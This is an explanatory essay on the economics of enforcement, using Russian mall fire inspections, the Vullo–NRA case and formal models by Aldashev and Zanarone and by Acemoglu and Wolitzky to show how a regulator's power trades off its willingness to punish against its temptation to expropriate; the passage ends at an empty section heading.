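# Enforcement and Expropriation: How a Regulator's Growing Power Changes Its Incentives, and What This Means for Oversight of Advanced AI

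## Why an enforcer needs reasons both to act and to hold back

Most rules depend on an enforcer to punish those who break them. The enforcer may be a ruler, a state, a regulatory agency or a single inspector, with the power to impose fines, close businesses, seize property or imprison people. Much of the research on the economics of law takes the enforcer's conduct as given and examines how everyone else responds to it. A smaller literature in economics and political science examines the enforcer's own incentives, including when it will punish violations and when it will leave law-abiding people alone. Governments face the same question when they decide what powers to give the bodies that oversee developers of advanced AI.

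Fire safety in Russian shopping malls shows both sides of the problem. In March 2018 a fire at the Winter Cherry mall in the Siberian city of Kemerovo killed 37 children and 23 adults, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Official Jailed Over 10 Years for Mall Fire Tragedy* (2023). According to an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018), the mall's only fire inspection, in 2016, took two days instead of the required 20 and found no violations. In Krasnoyarsk, another Siberian city, officials found in 2015 that the Babylon mall failed the fire standards completely, and a court ordered it to close in 2016. It stayed open and added a section for children's sports. The authorities shut it only after the Kemerovo fire and a second court ruling, as Meduza's *Following a deadly fire in March, Russian fire safety officials have shut* (2018) recounts. Officials who close malls can also face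 opposition. When they closed 18 shopping centres in Khabarovsk that spring, about 100 business owners protested.

An official who can close a mall can also ask for something in return for leaving it open. The Russian government had this danger in mind before the fire. In July 2015 President Putin signed a moratorium on inspections of small businesses, defined as those with turnover of up to $13.9 million, no more than 100 employees and a clean record over three years. Gershkovich reported in *After Kemerovo, More Russian Malls Could Light Up Like ‘Torches’* (2018) that many large malls qualified because small management companies ran them, and that hundreds escaped inspection. In the Bloomberg View column *A Deadly Fire in a Russian Mall Reveals a System's Lax Controls* (2018), Leonid Bershidsky described the measure as a popular way to stop government agencies from harassing private business.

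It is doubtful that the moratorium led to deaths in Kemerovo. The two accounts disagree about its dates, and a legal consultant told Gershkovich that inspectors announce their visits months ahead, so owners comply for the visit and then lapse, or pay to skip it. Still, a government that had taken power away from its inspectors because it feared they were harming business shut nearly a third of the country's malls within weeks of a disaster.

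*Endogenous enforcement institutions* (Aldashev and Zanarone, 2017) models the problem in general terms, using a ruler who enforces contracts and can also seize income. As an enforcer gains power, it becomes less tempted to shirk enforcement but more tempted to expropriate, meaning to take more than the agreed rules allow.

### The dilemma, and the models that leave it out

Before the model was developed, the political scientist Barry Weingast had described the fundamental political dilemma of an economic system: a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1995) concluded that thriving markets need a state that can credibly commit to honouring economic and political rights, and looked for the source of that commitment in the federal structures of England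 and the United States.

The dilemma cannot arise in much of economic theory, as a standard deterrence calculation shows. Suppose a firm gains 10 by leaving out a safety measure, and the regulator has an even chance of finding out. A fine of at least 20 makes the expected penalty at least as large as the gain, so the firm complies. This calculation leaves out the cost of imposing the fine and the possibility that whoever imposes it could fine the wrong firm.

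A fine may fail to deter a firm if the agency has no reason to impose it, or no reason to spare firms that comply. Suppose that imposing the fine costs the agency 6 in staff time and legal fees, while the money goes to the treasury. If the agency considers only this case, it will drop it, and a firm that foresees this will treat the fine as zero. Now suppose instead that the agency can take 20 from any firm within its reach, and does so whatever the firm's record. The firm loses 20 either way, so it still gains 10 by leaving out the safety measure. Expropriation therefore harms compliant firms and also removes their reason to comply.

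Besley and Persson (2009), in *The Origins of State Capacity*, pointed out that foundational models in economics take enforcement for granted. The Arrow–Debreu model, the standard mathematical account of a competitive economy, assumes "a government that flawlessly enforces contracts", and studies of optimal taxation assume that officials are able and willing to carry out any tax policy their information permits. Aldashev and Zanarone (2014), in *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions*, the working paper that became the 2017 article, made the same criticism of most of the literature on incentive contracts, incomplete contracts and property rights.

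Besley and Persson's own remedy is only partial. Their model doesn't take enforcement for granted, because a government can protect property and collect taxes only as far as it has already invested in courts, registers and a tax administration. But "property rights" in the model means protection against other private parties. Besley and Persson assume the government doesn't seize property, and they acknowledge that a complete theory would need safeguards against such seizure. The model therefore allows for a state too weak to enforce property rights, but not for one strong enough to endanger the people it protects.

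### What the future is worth to an enforcer

No higher authority can fine a sovereign ruler for breaking his word. This is the problem named in the title of Leonid Hurwicz's lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2008), which Aldashev and Zanarone cite. One remaining restraint is that the ruler will deal with the same people again.

An enforcer that deals with an industry only once has no reason to spend resources on punishment and a strong reason to take what it can. If the dealings recur, its misconduct today can leave it worse off later, because firms may leave, hide their income or stop investing. How much that later loss matters to the enforcer now depends on discounting, which means counting a later payment as worth less than the same payment now. At an interest rate r of 10 per cent, 100 due in a year is worth 100/1.1, or about 91, today, and 100 due in two years is worth about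 83. Each year of delay divides the value by 1 + r.

A steady payment S that starts next year and never stops has a simple value today:

S/(1 + r) + S/(1 + r)² + S/(1 + r)³ + … = S/r

At 10 per cent interest, a deposit of 1,000 yields 100 a year for ever, so a promise of 100 a year for ever is worth 1,000. At 5 per cent, the same promise is worth 2,000. For someone desperate or very impatient, whose rate is 50 per cent, it is worth only 200.

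Suppose an agency gains 100 a year from its arrangement with an industry, in fees, budget and the standing of its staff. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the arrangement has a continuation value of 1,000, which is what the agency would lose if cooperation ended. Suppose also that cooperation ends if the agency fails to punish a violator or seizes a firm's assets. If punishing a violator costs the agency 300, it will punish, since 300 is less than 1,000. If it could seize assets worth 1,500, it will seize them, since 1,500 is more than 1,000. Each comparison tests an incentive constraint, a condition that must hold for a party to do its part willingly. The first is the enforcement constraint and the second the non-expropriation constraint, and this agency meets only the first. A weaker agency, for which punishment costs 1,200 and seizure would bring in 400, meets only the second, so firms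 can trust it not to seize their assets but have no reason to believe its threats of punishment.

The length of the horizon matters as much as the interest rate. If the arrangement has a one-in-five chance of ending each year for reasons outside the agency's control, such as a new government or a reorganisation, its continuation value falls from 1,000 to about 267. The first agency would then be unwilling to spend even 300 on a punishment. Aldashev and Zanarone assume that all parties live forever, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than it would be over the length of most officials' careers.

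An agreement is self-enforcing when every party's incentive constraints hold, meaning that each would lose more in future cooperation by breaking it than it would gain today. Merchants have long relied on such agreements. A buyer who owes a supplier 50 and expects to gain 20 a year from their trade will pay without any court, because at a discount rate of 10 per cent that future trade is worth 200 to him. This is private ordering, in which the only penalty is the end of the relationship. Aldashev and Zanarone apply the same logic to the state. In their model, a ruler promises to punish breaches of contract and to respect property. Because he has a monopoly of force, the others can respond to a broken promise only by ceasing to cooperate.

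Such an agreement is possible but never guaranteed, because the same model always has a second outcome in which nobody works, nobody pays and the ruler punishes no one. If people expect the ruler to take whatever they produce, they produce nothing. The ruler then has no future income to protect, and so no reason to hold back if someone does produce something, which makes the expectation self-fulfilling. A regulator can end up in this outcome as easily with flawless statutes as with poor ones.

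### Shirking, capture, bribery and expropriation

People who distrust a regulator may have different failures in mind. Suppose an inspector finds a cinema's fire exit locked. If she doesn't report it, to avoid a week of paperwork and a court hearing, she is shirking. If she doesn't report it because her agency has come to treat cinema owners' interests as its own, whether through years of working closely with them or in hope of jobs with them, that is regulatory capture. If the owner pays her not to report it, that is bribery. If the exit is open but she threatens to close the cinema unless the owner hands over money or a share in the business, that is expropriation on a small scale.

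When an inspector shirks, is captured or takes bribes, the violator escapes and the audience bears the risk, whereas expropriation harms the cinema itself. The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can make another worse. A quicker procedure for closing buildings lets a lazy inspector do her job with less effort, but it also makes an extortionate inspector's threats more frightening. Keeping inspectors away, as the Russian moratorium did, protects honest owners from extortion and lets careless ones avoid inspection.

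The failures are hard to tell apart from the outside. A two-day inspection that finds nothing could have been done by a tired official or a bribed one. In the Winter Cherry case, courts have found bribery. The Investigative Committee of Russia says that in 2013 and 2014 the mall's co-owner, Vyacheslav Vishnevsky, paid 7 million rubles to a group led by the head of the regional construction inspectorate, for "illegal actions and inaction" in construction and fire supervision. He pleaded guilty to bribing her and received eight years in prison, RFE/RL reported. Meduza gives no reason why the order to close the Babylon mall went unused for two years. Not every payment to an inspector is a bribe in the sense used here. The kickbacks that Gershkovich's source described are bribes when they buy silence about an unsafe building, but they are closer to a ransom when the building is safe and the owner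 pays only to be rid of a visit.

One proposal after the fire was meant to change the inspector's incentives instead of her powers. Marina Bludyan, who worked on small-business policy for the ruling party, told Gershkovich that the state should make business owners buy insurance, because an insurer pays for the damage when it overlooks a fault. The insurer has a continuation value that shirking would destroy. But the insurer's employees do the inspecting, and an employee who takes a bribe leaves the loss with the company.

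A single act can also combine a failure to enforce with an attempt to take. In 2018 Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London, whose business in the state had broken insurance law. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights organisation, later alleged in a complaint quoted by the National Law Review that she told them her department was "less interested in pursuing" infractions unrelated to the NRA so long as Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. If that is true, the regulator was offering to shirk its duty to pursue real violations in return for control over whom a private company served, rather than for money. The Supreme Court unanimously held, in an opinion by Justice Sotomayor, that Vullo was free to pursue the violations but not to threaten enforcement in order to punish or suppress the NRA's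 advocacy, as the ABA Journal reported. The case reached the Court on appeal from a dismissal, so the justices had to take the allegations as true, as The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) stresses. They did not find that the conversation took place as described.

### Cheap punishment, good information and reach over assets

So far, "power" has stood for several things at once, and the trade-off looks different when we separate them. Aldashev and Zanarone's working paper gives each its own symbol. The punishment cost k is what the enforcer spends to inflict one unit of harm on a violator. The detection probability q is the chance that the enforcer learns of a violation in a form it can act on, for instance because an unbiased judge has verified and announced the breach. The expropriable share ψ (psi) is the fraction of people's income that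 the enforcer can seize before they move the money out of reach.

An enforcer may have plenty of one thing it needs and too little of another. The officials in Krasnoyarsk had all the information they needed about the Babylon mall, but for two years it did no good. A regulator's reach depends partly on what it regulates. A company whose main assets are contracts and staff may be able to move out of reach, whereas a mall cannot.

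The working paper treats seizure as almost effortless because a ruler need only detain people long enough to collect their money, while real punishment means detaining them for a long time at his own expense. Lowering the cost of punishment therefore does not by itself make expropriation more tempting. The weaker agency described earlier has a continuation value of 1,000, a punishment cost of 1,200 and 400 it could seize. If its punishment cost falls to 300 and nothing else changes, it meets both constraints and there is no trade-off. The trade-off appears when the agency that punishes for 300 can also seize more, in this case 1,500.

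The power to punish and the power to expropriate often grow together. Soldiers who can force a debtor into court can also seize his property, so Aldashev and Zanarone describe a general improvement in the technology of coercion as a fall in k accompanied by a rise in ψ. Besley and Persson note that, in civilian government, a good audit system may similarly help both markets to work and the state to tax. But the link depends on the enforcer's tools. A regulator that can levy a fixed fine by letter can punish easily but take little, while one that can only close firms puts a firm's entire income at risk whenever it opens a case.

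Better information has different effects in the 2014 working paper and the 2017 article. In the working paper, q enters only the enforcement constraint, so better courts can never make expropriation more tempting. In the article, faster courts relax the enforcement constraint but also tighten the non-expropriation constraint, and they can leave a country worse off if its ruler has few checks on his power.

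## The model with two constraints

Aldashev and Zanarone's model has three parties. A principal wants a job done, an agent can do it, and a ruler holds the only coercive power in the territory where they deal. The principal might be a merchant and the agent a builder hired to build a warehouse. The builder works before he is paid, so he runs two risks. The merchant may refuse to pay, which the ruler can protect him against. The ruler may also take the payment, and nobody can protect the builder against that.

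Aldashev and Zanarone presented an earlier version of the model, about whether coercive power should be centralised or dispersed among strong individuals, at a conference in 2012. The version with one principal, one agent and one ruler appeared in their working paper of January 2014. Their draft of May 2014 added imperfect courts and taxes on the agent to the main model. The results below come from that draft unless the text names another version. The numerical examples are illustrations and do not come from Aldashev and Zanarone.

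### The parties and the order of moves

In each period the agent either works or does not. Work costs him C and is worth V to the principal, where V is more than C. If V is 10 and C is 8, each period of work creates a surplus of 2 for the three parties to share. All three discount the future at the same rate r.

The ruler can harm either of the others, up to a limit. Inflicting harm L costs him kλ(L), where λ(L) is the coercive effort needed and k is the cost of each unit of effort. In the simplest case, λ(L) = L, so twice the harm costs twice as much. Aldashev and Zanarone include in this cost the soldiers, weapons and prisons, and also any distress the ruler feels at causing pain. The ruler can also seize up to a share ψ of income earned in his territory, at almost no cost, but he can't seize what the principal owns abroad.

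Events within a period follow a fixed order:

1. The principal makes an up-front transfer t to the ruler. If t is negative, the ruler subsidises the principal.
2. The agent decides whether to work.
3. The principal decides whether to pay the agent the promised bonus b.
4. The principal receives the value of the work.
5. The principal pays a share γ of that value in tax and the agent pays a share β of his bonus. The ruler may also punish either of them.

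Everyone can see whether the agent worked and whether the ruler seized anything or punished anyone. But if the principal fails to pay the bonus, the ruler gets usable information about it only with probability q. The agent has no reason to invent a complaint, because the punishment hurts the principal without paying the agent anything.

The order of moves explains why cooperation can fail altogether. A ruler who expects nothing from the future won't pay to punish anyone, so the principal would keep the 8 he promised, and the agent, foreseeing this, stays at home. This outcome is an equilibrium because each party is doing the best he can given what the others are doing. Its main use in the model is as a threat, since the parties can return to it if someone breaks the agreement.

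### Cooperation without coercion

Under private ordering, the ruler takes no part in enforcing the contract. All three parties cooperate until they observe a breach, and then they stop for good.

The bonus must cover the cost of the agent's work, so if the agent pays no tax, the smallest bonus he will accept is C, or 8 in the example. The principal is therefore tempted to keep C, and the ruler is tempted to seize a share ψ of it. If the agreed tax rate γ were below the maximum, ψ, the ruler would also be tempted to seize some of the principal's income. The parties can remove that temptation by setting γ equal to ψ, because the ruler then already receives all he could take from the principal.

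The only thing that restrains either of them is the surplus that future cooperation would bring, V − C in every period, which is worth (V − C)/r today. The up-front transfer can move that surplus between the principal and the ruler, but it can't make it any larger. There must be enough of it to outweigh both temptations added together:

(1 + ψ)C ≤ (V − C)/r

This is the private-ordering condition, and it is both necessary and sufficient. With V = 10, C = 8 and a ruler who can seize half of any income, the temptations add up to 12. Future cooperation is worth at least 12 only if r is no higher than about 0.17. At r = 0.4 it is worth 5, too little to stop the principal from keeping the bonus even if the ruler could seize nothing.

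This condition doesn't include the quality of the courts, q, because the agent knows without a judge whether he has been paid. The ruler could in principle deter breaches by raising the principal's tax after one. But this threat works only if the normal tax is below the maximum, and then the ruler could also raise it without any breach. Aldashev and Zanarone show that the extra temptation to do so outweighs the extra deterrence whenever the ruler hears of only some breaches.

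### What changes when the ruler punishes

The principal and the agent may instead rely on the ruler to punish breaches, an arrangement that Aldashev and Zanarone call the State. If the ruler learns that the principal kept the bonus, he raises the principal's tax to the maximum and inflicts a punishment L. Cooperation then resumes. If the ruler fails to punish, or seizes more than the agreed taxes, cooperation ends permanently.

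In a footnote to the January draft, Aldashev and Zanarone explain why the best arrangement has the agent go back to work for a principal who has just cheated him. If cooperation ended after a breach, the ruler would have no future income to protect and so no reason to pay for the punishment. Ending cooperation also would not hurt the principal, because the up-front transfer leaves the principal with no surplus in the arrangement that gives the ruler the strongest incentives.

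The enforcement constraint follows in three steps. First, the punishment must be large enough to deter. A principal who doesn't pay saves b for certain, and with probability q he suffers the punishment and the higher tax. To make breach unprofitable, L must be at least

b/q − (ψ − γ)V

Punishments must be harsher when courts are weaker. For example, if the ruler hears of four breaches in five, the threatened loss must be 10 to protect a bonus of 8. The term (ψ − γ)V is the extra tax the ruler can collect after a breach, which reduces the need for coercion.

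Second, the agent must keep C after tax, so the bonus must be C/(1 − β). If he pays a fifth of his income in tax, a job that costs him 8 requires a bonus of 10.

Third, the ruler must prefer to carry out the punishment. He loses the arrangement if he doesn't, and its value to him is greatest when the up-front transfer gives him the whole surplus. Putting the three steps together gives

kλ( C/[q(1 − β)] − (ψ − γ)V ) ≤ (V − C)/r

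The left side is the ruler's cost of carrying out the necessary punishment, and the right side is his continuation value. Aldashev and Zanarone call this the "horizontal" constraint because it concerns a contract between two parties of equal rank, neither of whom has coercive power.

The non-expropriation constraint compares the same continuation value with what the ruler could seize beyond the agreed taxes:

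(ψ − γ)V + (ψ − β)C/(1 − β) ≤ (V − C)/r

The first term is the extra he could take from the principal, and the second is the extra he could take from the agent's bonus. This constraint is "vertical" because it concerns how the ruler treats people below him. The agent works in every period if both constraints hold, and in none if either fails. In the January draft, the agent can choose how hard to work, so a tighter constraint may lead to less work instead of none.

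The term (ψ − γ)V appears in both constraints with opposite effects. A low agreed tax gives the ruler room to fine a principal who cheats, and fines cost him much less than imprisonment. But it gives him the same room to tax a principal who has done nothing wrong. Lowering the agreed tax therefore makes enforcement cheaper but also increases the ruler's temptation to expropriate.

Taxing the agent has the opposite effect. In the January draft, Aldashev and Zanarone left him untaxed, arguing that what held under private ordering held equally under the State. The May draft corrects this. When the ruler receives part of the bonus by agreement, he has less left to seize, which loosens the non-expropriation constraint. But the principal must then promise a larger bonus, which he is more tempted to withhold, so deterring him takes a harsher punishment. Because the ruler can inflict only so much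 harm, the parties cannot tax the agent enough to eliminate the ruler's temptation to expropriate.

Later papers take up the same tension. Aldashev and Zanarone (2021), in *Governance in the Wild*, argued that a government needs a stake in a firm's output to discourage it from expropriating the firm, but that this stake weakens the owners' incentives to honour contracts with suppliers. Aldashev, Rantakari and Zanarone (2023), in *Relationships in the Wild*, found a similar problem inside the firm, where less output remains to motivate the people who produce it if the ruler must receive a share.

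### A worked example of the range of workable power

The constraints become much simpler if the agent pays no tax, the principal pays the maximum and harm costs the ruler k per unit. The enforcement constraint is then

kC/q ≤ (V − C)/r

and the non-expropriation constraint is

ψC ≤ (V − C)/r

Now suppose a single number p, between 0 and 1, measures the ruler's power. As p rises, punishment becomes cheaper and the ruler can reach more of people's income. The simplest form is k = 1 − p and ψ = p. Take V = 10, C = 8, q = 0.8 and r = 0.4. The discount rate r is high for a single year, but equals about 9 per cent a year if each period lasts four years. The continuation value is 2/0.4, or 5, and neither temptation can exceed it.

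| Power p | Cost of punishing, kC/q | Gain from seizing, ψC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 2.4 | Ruler would not punish |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Cooperation possible |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 | Cooperation possible |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 | Ruler would seize |

Cooperation is possible only when p lies between 0.5 and 0.625. Below 0.5 the ruler would rather lose the arrangement than pay for a punishment. Above 0.625 he would rather seize the agent's bonus than wait for future income.

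The range is narrow, and small changes can close it. If the ruler hears of only 60 per cent of breaches instead of 80 per cent, the necessary punishment rises from 10 to about 13.3. He is then willing to inflict it only if his power is at least 0.625, which is also the most he can safely have, so the range shrinks to a single point. If he still hears of 80 per cent of breaches but the discount rate rises to 0.5, the continuation value falls to 4. Enforcement then requires p to be at least 0.6 and non-expropriation requires it to be at most 0.5, so no level of power satisfies both.

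The general condition comes from comparing the two limits. The enforcement constraint requires p to be at least 1 − q(V − C)/(rC), and the non-expropriation constraint requires it to be at most (V − C)/(rC). A workable p exists only if the lower limit does not exceed the upper one, which means

(1 + q)(V − C)/(rC) ≥ 1

The left side is 1.125 in the original example, exactly 1 with the weaker courts, and 0.9 with the higher discount rate. A more valuable relationship extends the workable range at both ends. If V rises from 10 to 11, the surplus grows by half and the range widens from 0.25 to about 0.94.

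These results depend on taxes being fixed. For a ruler with power 0.4, punishing would cost 6 and seizing would bring in 3.2. The parties can cut the principal's agreed tax from 40 to 22.5 per cent, so that the ruler can use a tax increase of 1.75 as part of the punishment. The temptation to avoid punishing and the temptation to seize then both equal 4.95, just under the limit of 5. With taxes adjusted like this, the safe range of power begins at 0.375 instead of 0.5. Taxing the agent can also raise the upper limit, if the ruler can punish more severely. A ruler who can inflict harm of up to 15, rather than the 10 needed when the agent is untaxed, could safely have power up to 0.75.

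The continuation value of 5 also assumes that the ruler receives the whole surplus, leaving the principal and the agent no better off than if they had never dealt with each other. This is less realistic for many enforcers. If the principal and the agent kept half the surplus, the arrangement would be worth only 2.5 to the ruler. At the fixed taxes, enforcement would then require p to be at least 0.75, and non-expropriation would require it to be at most about 0.31. An enforcer whose budget depends little on the value it protects may therefore have much weaker incentives than the size of the surplus suggests.

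The choice of k = 1 − p and ψ = p also matters. If the ruler's reach grew half as fast, so that ψ = p/2, he could seize at most 4. The upper limit would then disappear, and every level of power from 0.5 upwards would work.

### Temptation is not the same as expropriation

The trade-off concerns the ruler's temptation, which can grow without changing what he does. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example, the gain from seizing the bonus rises from 4 to 4.8. The ruler still leaves it alone, because taking it would lose him the continuation value of 5. If r were 0.25 or lower, the continuation value would be at least 8, the agent's whole bonus, so even a ruler able to seize all of it would hold back.

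A ruler whose power passes the upper limit may still never expropriate anything. The agent knows that a ruler with a power of 0.7 would take his bonus, so he doesn't work, and the ruler has nothing to take. The damage is that nobody builds the warehouses. Someone who looked only for seizures would find none, and might conclude that the ruler respected property.

Punishment can be equally hard to observe when enforcement works. In the cooperative equilibrium, the principal always pays, so the ruler never has to punish him. An agency that imposes no penalties may have deterred every violation, or it may be unwilling to punish any. These cases differ in how the agency would respond to a violation, which its record of penalties doesn't show.

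The definition of expropriation also excludes anything the parties agreed to, so the ruler can take a great deal without expropriating. In the simplified example, he taxes the principal at the highest rate he can enforce and ends up with the whole surplus. The model shows whether the work gets done, but not whether the ruler's share is fair.

### Which constraint binds, and what better courts do

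A constraint binds when it is the one that stops the parties from doing better. In the simplified version, the enforcement constraint is tighter when kC/q is larger than ψC, or equivalently when k is greater than qψ, and the non-expropriation constraint is tighter when k is less than qψ. The two temptations are equal at p = 1/(1 + q), about 0.56 when q is 0.8. A ruler with that much power can sustain cooperation at discount rates up to 0.45, higher than at any other level of power.

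Aldashev and Zanarone prove a more general version in which the parties also choose the taxes. For any level of expropriable income, there is a critical punishment cost, k*. Below k*, reducing the cost further doesn't affect whether the agent works, because enforcement is no longer the binding constraint. The critical cost rises with ψ, because a ruler who can seize more poses a greater threat to the agent than a principal who doesn't pay. It also rises with q, because better courts reduce the punishment needed.

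Suppose a reform improves the courts so that the ruler hears of 90 per cent of breaches instead of 80. With p at 0.45 and the other values as before, his cost of punishing would fall from 5.5, at which he would refuse, to about 4.9, and cooperation would become possible. With p at 0.7 the same reform would achieve nothing, because even with perfect courts the ruler could gain 5.6 by seizing a bonus, and the future is worth only 5 to him.

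Between these cases is a range where both constraints bind, because the parties have adjusted taxes to balance them. The ruler with a power of 0.4 is an example. Better courts would let him use smaller punishments, the parties could then raise the agreed tax again, and both temptations would fall. Limiting his reach over income would also help in this range.

Aldashev and Zanarone conclude from this that reformers should work on whichever constraint binds. If the agent's main fear is that the ruler will take his income, limits on the ruler are more urgent than better courts. They add that when one of the ruler's two credibility problems is binding, researchers and policymakers should ignore the other.

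That advice is reasonable in the 2014 model, where better courts are at worst useless. The same view appears in the October 2015 version, where Aldashev and Zanarone wrote that legal institutions relax the enforcement constraint and become less important relative to political institutions as a ruler's power grows. But in the 2017 article, they concluded that faster courts also tighten the non-expropriation constraint. In that case, it is no longer safe to ignore the constraint that isn't binding.

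The revised model fits the data better. The May 2014 draft had already reported that, in countries with weak constraints on the executive, slower and more complicated court procedures were associated with better economic results. Its model could explain why better courts might make no difference in such countries, but not why they might make things worse.

The article's abstract gives the new result but not its mechanism. One conjecture is that when courts bring disputes to light, they also show the ruler who has money and where they keep it. In the simplified constraints, a rise in q would then also raise ψ. A ruler with k = 0.4 and ψ = 0.6 can only just be trusted, because he could gain 4.8 by seizing but would lose 5. If a court reform raised q from 0.8 to 0.9 and also raised ψ to 0.65, the cost of punishing would fall from 4 to about 3.6, but the gain from seizing would rise to 5.2, more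 than the 5 he would lose. The ruler would be more willing to enforce contracts, but the agent would stop working. Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, and they might call for different safeguards.

### When coercive enforcement beats private ordering

Handing enforcement to the ruler changes which temptations the future surplus must outweigh. Under private ordering, the surplus must outweigh the principal's temptation to keep the bonus plus the ruler's temptation to seize it, a total of (1 + ψ)C. Under the State, fear of punishment stops the principal from keeping the bonus, so the surplus only has to outweigh the larger of the ruler's two temptations, to shirk or to expropriate.

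If punishment is cheap enough that expropriation is the larger temptation, the State always has the advantage, because ψC is smaller than (1 + ψ)C. As punishment becomes more expensive, the State's advantage shrinks and eventually disappears. In the simplified version with fixed taxes, the State sustains cooperation more easily when

k < q(1 + ψ)

and private ordering does so when k is higher. Aldashev and Zanarone prove that a critical punishment cost of this kind, which they call k**, also exists when the parties can adjust taxes, and that it rises with the ruler's power to tax. A greater reach over income therefore favours the State in this comparison, even though it makes expropriation more tempting. Under private ordering it adds to a temptation that the surplus must already cover, whereas under the State, when punishment is costly, it lets the ruler replace some coercion with higher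 taxes.

The single index of power shows how one system can give way to the other. Suppose V is still 10 and C is still 8, but the parties are more patient, with r = 0.2, so future cooperation is now worth 10. The ruler now hears of 60 per cent of breaches. Private ordering works as long as p is no higher than 0.25, because a stronger ruler would be too tempted by the bonus. With the same fixed taxes, enforcement by the ruler works when p is 0.25 or higher. As coercive power grows, the parties do best to move from private enforcement to the State. Aldashev and Zanarone connect this shift with the decline of the Law Merchant, the medieval system in which traders punished cheats by boycotting them.

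The shift from private cooperation to enforcement by the ruler can leave a gap. If the ruler heard of only half of all breaches, he would need a power of at least 0.375 before he was willing to punish at those taxes. With a power between 0.25 and 0.375, he would be strong enough to spoil private cooperation but too weak to replace it.

Aldashev and Zanarone also use the comparison to show that private ordering can be the better system even when q is 1 and every breach comes to light. Economists often explain private ordering by the difficulty of proving a breach to an outsider. Suppose that each unit of harm costs the ruler 3 and that he can seize half of any income. To protect a bonus of 8, he would have to spend 24 on punishment, while the combined temptations under private ordering are only 12, so the merchants would do better to settle the matter themselves.

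Other models of the same choice emphasise different costs. In *A Theory of Equality Before the Law*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2018) contrasted the "carrot" of future cooperation with the "stick" of coercive punishment. In their model, a community that relies only on the carrot has little coercion and little inequality, but its members put in little effort. Aldashev and Zanarone's State uses both, controlling the principal with the stick and the ruler with the carrot. In their comparison, however, they consider only whether cooperation can last, not how equally the parties share its benefits.

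Private ordering and State enforcement may also interfere with each other. Aldashev and Zanarone compare pure private ordering with pure State enforcement, and assume that the parties can coordinate on the better one. Masten and Prüfer (2011), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, found that communities and courts tend to support cooperation in different kinds of transaction, but that having courts makes community enforcement less effective. If so, people who hand enforcement to a ruler may be unable to return to their old methods if he later abuses his power.

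Aldashev and Zanarone suggest that the same choice arises inside companies. A chief executive can enforce managers' promises to their staff, for instance by dismissing a manager who withholds a promised promotion, even when the post will be hard to fill. The same authority lets the chief executive cancel bonuses that people have earned. A firm can therefore leave managers and staff to rely on their continuing relationship, or it can enforce their agreements through such dismissals, in which case staff must trust the chief executive not to cancel their bonuses.

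## How those under an enforcer can punish it

The ruler in Aldashev and Zanarone's model keeps his promises only because he expects to lose the builder's and the merchant's cooperation if he breaks one.

Withdrawing cooperation hurts an enforcer only if the enforcer needs that cooperation. Roger Myerson, writing on the credibility of autocrats, pointed out that a contender for power has to promise rewards to his supporters. Once he has defeated his rivals, he may no longer need those supporters and may be tempted to break his promises. People who foresee this will hesitate to support him, so a leader who remains bound by rules after winning can have an advantage. A regulatory agency funded by general taxation resembles the ruler who has already won, because its budget may not depend on the firms it oversees.

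### Why cooperation should survive a violation

A community with an enforcer can deter its members from breaking rules by having the enforcer punish the violator or by having everyone else stop cooperating. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) works out which combination of the two supports the most cooperation.

In the simplest version of the model, a group consists of several producers and one enforcer. In each period, every producer decides how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone else, such as a shared irrigation system. A producer who gives up x to contribute provides a benefit of f(x) to each of the others, including the enforcer. Everyone sees how much each producer contributed. The enforcer may then punish a producer, giving up y to inflict harm of g(y).

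When punishment is effective enough, the best arrangement is what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call a "one-time enforcer punishment equilibrium". The enforcer punishes a producer who contributes too little, and he does so only once. In the next period everyone, including the violator, contributes as before. But if the enforcer lets the violator off, all the producers stop contributing for good. With N producers and a discount rate of r, two equations give the highest contribution and the harshest punishment that the group can sustain:

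x = g(y)

y = N f(x)/r

In the first equation, the amount a producer saves by contributing nothing equals the harm he would suffer for it. The second equation is the enforcement constraint, where the enforcer's continuation value is the producers' future contributions.

As in Aldashev and Zanarone's model, withdrawing cooperation after a violation weakens the enforcer's reason to punish. A hypothetical example shows when this effect outweighs the extra deterrence. Suppose five producers each contribute something worth 5 a year to every other member, including the enforcer, and the discount rate is 25 per cent. The enforcer receives 25 a year, so the arrangement is worth 100 to him and he will spend up to 100 to keep it. If each unit he spends on punishment costs the violator 2, a violator can expect to lose 200.

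Suppose that after a violation the other four producers also stop contributing for a year, while the violator goes on contributing to make amends. The violator loses 20 next year, which is worth 16 today. But the enforcer loses the same 16, so he will spend only 84 on the punishment, which reduces the violator's payoff by 168. The violator's total loss falls from 200 to 184.

The comparison reverses if the enforcer is weak. When each unit of his effort causes the violator only half a unit of harm, punishment alone threatens a loss of 50. Adding the one-year stoppage reduces the enforcer's part to 42 but contributes 16, for a total of 58. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the switch happens where one unit of the enforcer's effort causes one unit of harm, which is a punishment cost k of 1 in Aldashev and Zanarone's notation. A group with a weaker enforcer should combine his punishments with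 a temporary withdrawal of cooperation or, if producers can exclude one person from the benefits, with ostracism of the violator. If the enforcer is almost powerless, the group does nearly as well without his punishments, by threatening to end cooperation altogether.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that the enforcer should not spread each punishment over several years, because a violator still waiting for the rest of his punishment would be less willing to contribute in the meantime.

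This reasoning does not apply to an enforcer who fails to act. If the producers kept contributing after he let a violator off, he would receive his 25 a year whether or not he punished anyone, so he would never pay for a punishment. The producers therefore still have to threaten to stop contributing if he fails to punish a violator.

Leaving ordinary violations to the enforcer also makes cooperation less vulnerable to mistakes. If the whole community stops cooperating whenever someone breaks a rule, one mistake can end cooperation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite accounts of Somalia in which small transgressions set off long feuds or even wars between clans. In their equilibrium, cooperation ends only if a producer errs and the enforcer then errs too. If each errs one time in a hundred, the chance that cooperation ends falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

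### Enforcers who can also seize

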